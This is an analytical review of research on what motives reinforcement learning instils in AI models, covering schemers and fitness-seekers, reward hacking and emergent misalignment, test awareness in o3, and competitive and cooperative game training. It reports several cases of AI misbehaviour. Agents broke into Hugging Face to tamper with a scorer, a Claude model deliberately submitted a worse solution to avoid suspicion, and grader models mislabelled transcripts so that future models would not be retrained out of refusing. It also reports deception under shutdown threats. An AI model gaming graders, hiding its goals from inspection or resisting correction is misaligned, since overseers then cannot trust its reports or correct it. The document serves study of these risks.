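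Mallen and Shlegeris define motives so broadly that a tendency to close every bracket counts as one. They acknowledge that their definition can fit any behaviour, because whatever an AI does can be described as the result of many narrow drives to do exactly that. So the theory can be proved wrong only if someone uses it to predict which motives a particular kind of training will favour.

### A coding agent with ten tests

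Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, another network that rates the answer. Suppose one of ten tests wrongly requires an incorrect output, so correct code passes nine. Suppose also that the reward model gives 1 point to a report that admits a test failed and 2 points to a confident, flattering report.

| Agent | What it wants | Tests passed | Rating | Reward | Likely behaviour after deployment |
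|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solver | Code that does what the user needs | 9 | 1 | 10 | Writes correct code and points out faulty tests |
| Fitness-seeker | A high reward | 10 | 2 | 12 | Does whatever it thinks a grader would reward |
| Schemer | Power later, for some other goal | 10 | 2 | 12 | Works well until it sees a good chance to take power |
| Mixture of narrow drives | Passing tests and pleasing readers | 10 | 2 | 12 | Keeps doing both, and is hard to predict where neither applies |

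The fitness-seeker, the schemer and the mixture all write code specifically to pass the faulty test, and all flatter the reader. They earn the same reward and behave differently only after training.

A fitness-seeker wants reward, or whatever else directly causes training to keep its motives. Mallen and Shlegeris think it would quite likely keep behaving as if it might still be in training, which makes it easier to control than a schemer. But its good behaviour depends on someone grading it. Some fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed system more than reward. To tell them apart from those that mainly want reward, developers could credibly promise a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward would accept, even if it knew that its developers would then try to train the tendency away. One that wants to keep its influence would refuse, to avoid being detected.

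A schemer's final goal could be almost anything, from paperclips to animal welfare, but instrumental convergence makes its behaviour easier to predict. Scheming also has disadvantages for the schemer, which may mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught, or lose reward by deliberately doing poor work on safety research.

Selection and prior likelihood can be combined in a simple calculation. Treat the four agents in the table as rivals for influence inside one network. If q_i is a rival's share at the start, R_i its reward, η the speed of learning and n the number of updates, then

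$$\text{share}_i \propto q_i\, e^{\eta n R_i}$$

Suppose the honest solver starts with 90 percent, the mixture with 6, the fitness-seeker with 3 and the schemer with 1, and let η be 0.05. After 10 updates, the honest solver has 77 percent. After 50, it has 6 percent, while the mixture has 57, the fitness-seeker 28 and the schemer 9. The last three remain in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 because training didn't favour any of them over the others.

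The calculation shows how a small flaw in the reward can eventually lead training to replace honest behaviour, and why this might not happen if training is limited, although real networks don't contain four neatly separate competitors. Mallen and Shlegeris believe that many current models never use certain tricks during training that would earn more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

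### What decides between equally fit motives

Mallen and Shlegeris use "priors" to mean everything other than selection that makes a motive more or less likely. Some priors favour general motives. A wish for reward works in every situation, so a network may need fewer parameters for it than for a separate drive for each situation. Training also strengthens the wish to score well whenever the agent meets an unfamiliar task where its narrow drives don't help but it can tell what would score well. But if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, one narrow drive for each kind might be enough.

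Speed, by contrast, favors narrow habits over schemers, because a habit needs hardly any reasoning, while a schemer has to keep working out why a high score now will serve its goal later. A schemer that only pursues reward in training might also lose its original goal through disuse and become a fitness-seeker.

Another argument for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. A reader objected that the number of such goals shows nothing unless one knows which goals a neural network tends to learn. The objection is right, for the same reason that the size of the space of possible minds doesn't show that AI minds would be alien.

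Developers also examine a trained model before they release it. If they find that its main goal is reward, they can change the training and try again, so inspection works against motives that reinforcement learning may favour. But a model that is good at scheming will try to pass the inspection by hiding its goals. Repeated inspection could therefore select for models with good intentions or for models that hide bad ones well, depending on how much the developers can see.

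The order of events in training may matter too. An AI caught using a trick early on may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find it somewhat plausible that many motives depend on such accidents, in which case their theory would predict little.

The theory also leaves out reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and perhaps revises them. Mallen has since said he wished he had made this clearer, and that reflection might be the main cause of an advanced AI's motives. He expects culture to matter too, as it does for people, once AIs can remember and communicate reliably. The theory is therefore more useful for AIs that largely keep the motives training gave them than for AIs that reconsider them.

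### When cheating leads to worse behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat at programming can begin to misbehave in other ways. They used programming tasks with exploitable flaws from Anthropic's own training, and told the models about the flaws either in the prompt or through invented documents added to the training text. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and faked agreement with their training.

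MacDiarmid and colleagues found that describing the cheating as acceptable in the instructions during training largely prevented it from leading to wider misbehaviour, although the models still cheated. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. One explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't suggest a bad character, just as writing insecure code doesn't when the user has asked for it.

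A different explanation is based on selection. If the instructions forbid cheating but the reward favours it, training strengthens disobedience. If the instructions permit cheating, an obedient agent can pass all ten tests in the example above, so obedience no longer lowers its score. Mallen and Shlegeris describe inoculation prompting this way, but their essay appeared after Anthropic's result, so the theory fits the result but didn't predict it. It also doesn't explain why cheating at programming should lead to sabotage, which training didn't reward, so that link must come from what the models had learned earlier.

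Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. They scored it on ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether it would blackmail someone to block a new system for monitoring AIs. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned. But if the training prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

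Jose and Stastny also tried to grant permission in advance. They trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The models came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, the four runs trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. If the documents had no effect, the probability of those four runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

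A model's statements about cheating are therefore poor evidence of what it will learn from cheating. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link in the model between cheating and bad behaviour. Their attempt to create a new link, between cheating and judging actions by their consequences, worked as intended. They tested only one model on one set of tasks, and a larger set of documents might have worked better.

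Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have been less successful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports experiments on four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to cheat, but the effects on their other behavior were uneven. In one test, the model manages investments alongside a human colleague and learns that the company will expand its role if the colleague breaks the rules. One small model that had learned to cheat framed the colleague in 65 percent of attempts, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of a standard set of questions. Giving models permission to cheat didn't clearly reduce the effects on their other behavior.

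Golechha and colleagues also found that the original scoring exaggerated the problem in small models by counting some garbled or confused text as evidence of strategy, so they replaced it with a stricter version. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from differences in how researchers count misbehaviour.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), found almost no wider misalignment in models that learned to cheat on tasks. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on many tasks with different flaws and left the models to discover the flaws themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Both models also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, but they scored about the same as before on tests of sabotage, deception and cooperation with malicious people. They didn't become misaligned even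 when they were told in training that cheating was a clear sign of a misaligned AI and cheated anyway.

The same two models do become broadly misaligned if they learn to imitate insecure code, so they aren't immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a "toolkit" of tricks and a mild preference for using them. They add that invented documents, which these models' training didn't include, may lead a model to associate cheating with a malicious character.

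Mallen and Shlegeris expected varied tasks to favour general motives, since narrow drives help less on a new task. Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks were more varied than those at the Security Institute, yet the models often gave up after their first idea for cheating failed. We can explain this afterwards by supposing that the tasks weren't varied enough or the training was too short, but the theory didn't predict it. The result is evidence that these models, at least, have a mixture of narrow drives.

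None of these studies found a strange new goal. When wider misbehaviour appeared, it took forms people would recognise, such as blackmail and framing a rival.

### Odd reasoning and awareness of tests

The reasoning that models write before they answer can be stranger than their actions. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of o3, an OpenAI model, in situations that tempted it to deceive. o3 sometimes wrote that a situation looked like a test, and this affected how often it misbehaved. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked this awareness over a part of o3's training that rewarded only ability. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tests.

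Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behavior they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the situation described to the model. Metagaming increased in ordinary engineering tasks too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning barely changed.

During training, o3's vocabulary also became odd. It increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be judging it. It used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for many different things connected with AI safety, and in five of the tests it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Researchers had to read a lot of text before they understood what these words meant.

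The words are unfamiliar, but a student who wonders what the examiner is looking for is thinking about much the same thing. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the villainous persona that appears in models trained on insecure code. Successful cheating also remained rare throughout this part of the training, so the model was thinking more about its graders even though it was rarely rewarded for fooling them. This suggests that the model was pursuing its score rather than alien drives, but the evidence is weak because a model can think about a grader without wanting to satisfy it.

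In one test, the model learns that a high score will prevent its release, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its awareness of being tested increased during training only in this version, not in an otherwise similar one where a low score would prevent release. The model's attention to the test therefore depended on the consequences of its score and wasn't just a verbal habit.

Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have gained better reasons to be honest, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. In the test that encouraged deliberate failure, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

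Written reasoning can mislead in other ways. In some training runs, Golechha and colleagues penalised models for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Some of these models wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. The finding comes from only a few training runs, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a full account of its motives.

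### Following the grader

A better test of whether a model acts to satisfy its grader is to change its beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

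If only one copy had learned about the grader's taste, a change in its behaviour would be hard to interpret. It might have concluded that users have the same taste, or the documents might just have reminded it of a particular option. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority and compared the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - P(f \mid \text{grader wants not-}f)$$

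Here f is some behaviour, and the other authority always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. A model that ignores the grader has a gap of zero or less.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, but 9 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points. The gap also tended to grow over training in tests of programming style, where the grader and the user preferred different ways of writing the same code. It stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

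This is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to pursue the score. It is also the closest thing to a successful prediction. Mallen and Shlegeris had argued that more training should favour motives such as reward-seeking, and a commenter guessed that late versions of o3 would be much more inclined than other models to do whatever earned reward. The guess wasn't especially risky, because the September 2025 study had already described o3's reasoning about tests, but nobody had yet measured whether o3's behaviour depended on what it believed about the grader.

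Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants reward as a means to something else, because both would do what the grader rewards as long as the grader matters to them.

The method gave a surprising result for two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, apparently the ones that Yudelson and Ivanov studied. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, reports that the average gap for GPT-OSS rose from 33 to 86 points in a test of programming style, while Kimi's changed far less. Yudelson and Ivanov had concluded that GPT-OSS learned tricks rather than a general drive for reward. The results are compatible if GPT-OSS will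 readily please a grader whose wishes it knows but makes little effort to discover them. In the programming test, GPT-OSS had already learned from the documents what the grader liked.

A model that wants a high score can also choose to score below the maximum. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a version of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, obtained the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A narrow drive to pass tests wouldn't lead to this, but a fitness-seeker or a schemer would have a reason to do it.

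### Flattery

Many tasks have no automatic test, so developers train on ratings from people or from reward models that imitate people. Raters may prefer answers that agree with them. In the coding example, a flattering report received one extra point, so training would tend to strengthen flattery even though nobody had asked for it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes an experiment that deliberately rewards flattery. A small Qwen model has medical conversations and gets part of its reward for telling people what they want to hear. The researchers compared remedies that included penalising the flattery and describing it as permitted, and the best remedies left the model performing about as well as one trained without the flaw in its reward.

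Length can become a target in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses evidence that models will persistently write longer answers if the reward doesn't separate length from quality. This tendency is easy to explain as a narrow drive, but flattery is harder to classify. A model might flatter out of habit, because it wants users to like it, or because it expects a grader to approve.

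These possibilities lead to different predictions. A model that flatters to get reward would stop if it came to believe that graders dislike flattery and users enjoy it, while a model that flatters to please users would continue. Højmark and colleagues tested their method for detecting this sort of difference on three copies of GPT-OSS, having trained one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. But they had created those motives on purpose, by training on examples, and ordinary flattery may well come from a mixture of motives.

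Whatever its cause, flattery isn't alien, because people also flatter those who judge them, and often can't say whether they are being kind or seeking an advantage. But a familiar motive can still be a bad one to rely on, since a flattering doctor may leave a patient worse off than a blunt one would.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

The best evidence about motives outside a planned experiment comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days working at OpenAI before reporting on the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

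According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), agents most often wrote that they were joining the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted the solution to a particular task, or passwords and computing resources that the group could share. The agents also went to great lengths to make their cheating look legitimate, because they mistakenly believed the scorer would fail them if it saw clear signs of cheating. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

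The agents' behavior looks much more like pursuit of the score than pursuit of an alien goal. They also showed little interest in harming or dominating anyone, so they don't seem to resemble the malicious models that training on insecure code can produce. A schemer planning to gain power over people would probably have cared more about what people saw. But the evidence comes mostly from the agents' own reasoning during a single week, and such reasoning can leave out important motives.

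The theory fits the attack reasonably well. Training that rewards a score should favour agents that find out how the score works, as Mallen and Shlegeris had said in general terms. They hadn't predicted that agents would attack another company to find this out, or help each other on such a scale. Some agents agreed to end their own attempts early so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted.

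That sacrifice is hard to explain as simple reward-seeking. The training method described at the start of this section credits each attempt only with its own reward, so it should weaken any tendency to give up one's own score for others. Perhaps the agents that volunteered had concluded that they would fail and had nothing to lose. They may have learned from human writing how members of a team behave, or have cared about the group's success. These explanations predict different behaviour when an agent would have to give up a score it expected to get in order to help the others.

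## Language models rewarded for winning or for cooperating

Researchers have begun to train language models under competitive pressure like that of a market or an election, where one side often gains only if another loses. This differs from training a model to write code, where passing the tests takes nothing away from anyone else. Other researchers have rewarded models for cooperating.

### Training models to win an audience

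*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated readers chose the one they preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all the readers, with a different character for each.

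El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that most readers chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the readers thought. The cost for one text was then

$$-\log p(m) - \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log p(t_i)$$

where m is the winning version with its reasoning and t_i is reader i's opinion of the two versions. Imitation alone uses only the first term.

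They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories per task. GPT-4o compared each text with its source and flagged false claims and other problems. These are the results of the method that includes readers' opinions, in percent:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
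| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 | Disinformation | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | Disinformation | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons. False claims became more common in every row except the last, although the models had been told to be truthful. In one pitch, a model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, a model gave the number of deaths as 80 instead of 78.

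The abstract's figures look more dramatic because they are relative increases, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation in Qwen's posts. Two of the abstract's comparisons also combine different training runs. One pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points.

### Did the models change, or only their pitches?

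Competition could increase deception simply because false claims win. Suppose a share d of the original posts contain a falsehood, and a false post beats a true one with probability w. The share of winning posts that contain a falsehood is then

$$d' = d^2 + 2d(1-d)w$$

If 2 percent of posts are false and a false version beats a true one 60 percent of the time, choosing the winner of two versions raises the false share to about 2.4 percent. Even if false versions always won, the share would stay just under 4 percent, because choosing between two versions can at most double it.

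Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, so it probably did more than copy the falsehoods in the winning texts. It may have learned a vivid, specific style that leads it to invent details. Training on a narrow set of texts may also have made it more careless. When El and Zou trained Qwen on sales by imitation alone, misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, though the model won almost no more contests. Training another copy on versions picked at random would help show how much of the increase came from competition.

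The results also don't show whether the models acquired a motive to deceive. Changing 78 deaths to 80 has no obvious advantage, and GPT-4o's check couldn't distinguish a lie from a mistake. El and Zou looked for problems only in the kind of text each model was trained to write. A model trained on sales might also mislead a patient who asks for medical advice, or it might have learned only to write bolder advertisements. The models wrote each text without seeing the competing version, so this was training in persuasion more than in how to treat a rival.

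*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents that improved their strategies solely to win converged on deception, and that these deceptive strategies worked better in other competitive environments than honest ones did. This shows that deception is useful in many contests, but not that the agents would deceive someone who wasn't an opponent.

### Moral rewards in games

Tennant and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2024, training a language model with moral rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some rewards were utilitarian, based on an action's consequences for everyone, and others were deontological, based on whether the action broke a moral rule.

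Whether an agent cooperates can depend on how its reward is defined. In Leibo and colleagues' version of the game, players get 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. If an agent is rewarded with both players' combined points, cooperating earns it 6 instead of 4 when its partner cooperates, and 4 instead of 2 when its partner defects, so it should always cooperate.

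Suppose instead that the agent keeps only its own points but loses 3 if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. It now does better by cooperating with a partner who keeps cooperating, since defecting would earn only 4 − 3 = 1. It should still defect against a partner who keeps defecting, because 1 is better than 0. With either reward, the agent does worse by exploiting a partner who always cooperates, even one who can't retaliate, whereas a selfish player would gain by doing so.

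The model that Tennant and colleagues trained also behaved more morally in similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that this doesn't prove the model learned anything general, because the test games were too similar to the training game and the training was too long. This seems fair, because a model that learned to pick the cooperative option in one table of payoffs may do the same in another without caring about the other player.

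*Pedagogical Games* reports the best evidence so far of wider effects. The researchers trained models only on games described in numbers, with no moral language, and then tested them in interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 percent, but only after training on repeated public goods games, and only when the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games didn't produce the effect.

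In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, a player who contributes 1 point gets back only half a point, while the group receives 2. One guess about why these games generalise better is that a player can't easily reward or punish one particular person, so a habit of returning favours isn't enough. "Up to 35 percent" is the best result, and the drop in harmful actions could come from greater caution rather than concern for others.

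Games where the other player can retaliate are especially poor evidence of motive. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained one version of GPT-4o on examples generated from a purely selfish formula and another on examples that gave some weight to morality. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The selfish version consistently proposed equal splits, which makes sense for a selfish player who expects the other to refuse anything less.

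A model can also start to cooperate without being trained to. Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, in *Alignment Propagation*, trained a single agent to cooperate and found that cooperation spread to untrained agents that interacted with it. The untrained agents' parameters stayed the same, so the change in their behaviour came from the conversation. To show that training has changed a model's motives, researchers therefore have to test it away from the partners that taught it to cooperate.

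### Self-play that improves reasoning

Self-play also works with language models. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three zero-sum games, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss: noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game. A single model played both sides, and training strengthened whatever led to a win.

Winning is easier in some roles than in others, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that role in that game. If the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.3, a win (worth 1) counts as 0.7 and a loss (worth −1) as −1.3. Without this correction, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning.

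After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although the training contained no mathematics problems. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7. Llama 3.1 8B improved much less, from 23.9 to 25.9.

The models seem to have carried some ways of thinking from the games into mathematics. Late in training, they worked through a problem case by case in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected gains in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions.

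In one poker hand, a model holding the lowest card worked out that calling a bet would lose 2 chips and folding only 1, so it folded. This is a small example of conditional deference, since the same calculation would lead it to bet with the highest card. Self-play of this kind therefore teaches the skill an agent needs to defer only when it is weaker. It doesn't show whether the agent would use that skill against people.

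Liu and colleagues measured reasoning scores and win rates. Training on all three games raised the model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash in a game called Truth and Deception from 49.6 to 84.0 percent. The team did not test whether the model became less honest with users or more inclined to treat other agents as rivals. Such tests would take little compute compared with the training, and they are becoming more relevant as researchers expand the method. *GameSmith* (2026), for example, scales up zero-sum self-play with synthesised games.

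### Bosses, subordinates and fellow models

Language models respond to differences in power even when nobody has trained them to. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) finds that high-status agents persuade others more often, and low-status agents comply more often with harmful requests. These effects were strongest early in a conversation and weaker in some larger models. Preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, made no significant difference to the effects.

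*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies cooperation among language-model agents with unequal authority. In some of its case studies, agents exploit their power or mislead others with false information. The agents ran on commercially available models, so the experiment shows how existing models act in a powerful role, but not what training them to defer would do.

One often-repeated result seems to concern how models treat each other. According to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Anthropic found that models graded a transcript more favourably if a bad grade would get its author "punished". The original report, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes something slightly different.

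Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 transcripts according to whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied with an instruction. Sonnet had refused each time for ethical reasons, for example when ordered to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers told the models that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of refusing like this. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrongly labelled the transcripts "compliant" in 74.4 percent of cases. When told that developers would instead use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this training, it gave the wrong label in 3.3 percent of cases.

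The 74 percent in the review therefore comes from a single model. In the first version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 gave it 11.1 percent of the time. In the second version, Claude Mythos Preview's rate was 16.7 percent. The differences between companies mean little, because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

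The graders seem to have protected a kind of behaviour more than a particular author. Some wrote that an honest label would teach future models to obey harmful orders, and some Opus 4.8 graders thought they were protecting future versions of themselves. Lynch and colleagues did not vary anyone's power. Repeating the test with transcripts from a weaker model, a stronger model and a person would show whether the graders favour particular authors.

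We can learn something about deference from this result because the graders were weaker than their developers, who control the training and can replace them. Yet when Lynch and colleagues let the graders decline to answer, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7 percent of the time in the first version. An openly disobedient grader would have declined, whereas these answers looked obedient but worked against the instruction.

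### Stories about winners and servants

All of these experiments share a difficulty, because the models had already learned about rivalry and submission from human writing, which contains pushy salesmen, ruthless politicians and obedient clerks. Training a model to sell may only make it more likely to imitate a salesman, which it could already do. This is an example of selecting a persona. The agents in Gathering and hide-and-seek had no such characters to imitate, so any competitive behaviour they showed must have come from the game.

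More preference tuning did not strengthen the effect, as it probably should have if training to please users had taught models to obey high-status agents. The models may instead have learned this from text in which subordinates obey their superiors.

*Lying to Win* (2026) found a similar effect with prompts alone. None of the three models deceived anyone in a game without threats, and telling them that they could lose changed almost nothing. But when the prompt threatened to shut them down, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 26.7 percent of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42 percent, while GPT-4o never did. A desire to survive would explain the deception, but so would familiarity with the many stories in which an AI lies to avoid being switched off.

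By shaping a model's persona, training can also affect its behaviour in situations very different from the training examples. Anthropic found that training Claude on a small set of conversations where it advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to zero in tests where it acted as an agent, even though the conversations didn't show Claude handling such tests itself. It may have learned something general about the kind of character it should be. The fall in harmful actions after training on public goods games could have a similar cause, because a model that has read about economics might recognise the game from its numbers and know what a public-spirited player does.

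The factors that change an agent's behaviour should show whether it is playing a persona or calculating its advantage. An agent that calculates its advantage will respond to the odds and the stakes, while one playing a servant will respond to cues about its role. If the servant is loyal, the agent might keep deferring when it becomes stronger.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a language model to defer to stronger agents and then made it the stronger side. Existing methods would be enough to do this inside a game:

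1. Set up contests over a prize. Tell both agents their chances of winning as plain numbers, without words such as "boss" that suggest a role.
2. Train several groups of copies. In one group the learner is always weaker. In another it is sometimes stronger and pays a penalty if it fights then. A third gets extra reward for fighting. A comparison group plays the same contests for rewards that don't depend on its choices.
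3. Stop training, remove the penalty and make the learner stronger. If training continued, the learner could simply adapt to the new rewards.
4. Change the odds, the prize and the names of the roles one at a time.
5. Test the same copies outside the game, for example by having them share scarce computing time with a weaker model or follow a user whom they could easily overrule.

The prize matters because it can reveal a calculation. If winning is worth V and losing a fight costs D, an agent that gets nothing for deferring should fight when its chance of winning, x, satisfies

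$$x > \frac{D}{V + D}$$

With V = 4 and D = 6, as in the contest used to examine Ngo's proposal, the threshold is 60 percent. If the prize rises to 14, it falls to 30 percent. Three possible results of the training would therefore look different:

| What the learner acquired | Its chance of winning rises to 90 percent | The prize rises from 4 to 14 | The roles become "king" and "servant" |
|---|---|---|---|
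| A fixed rule to give way | Still defers | Still defers | Still defers |
| A habit of weighing gains against losses | Fights | Fights at lower odds than before | No change |
| A submissive character learned from text | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Changes with its role |

Researchers should run the same experiment on small networks trained from scratch. If those networks also defer after the reversal, human stories can't be the reason. Each kind of training also needs many runs, since chance may decide between tendencies that earn the same reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments, so this scale is feasible, at least with simpler agents.

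A language model might not believe the penalty is gone, or might suspect it is still being graded. Researchers could adapt the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3, teaching some copies of the model that graders reward winning and others that graders reward giving way. If deference depends on what the model believes graders reward, it is deferring to its grader rather than to the other player.

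A model that began to fight as soon as it was stronger would clearly have learned to defer only while it was weaker. If it kept giving way, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model would be stronger only inside the game. Its developers could still retrain it or switch it off, so it might still have a reason to defer.
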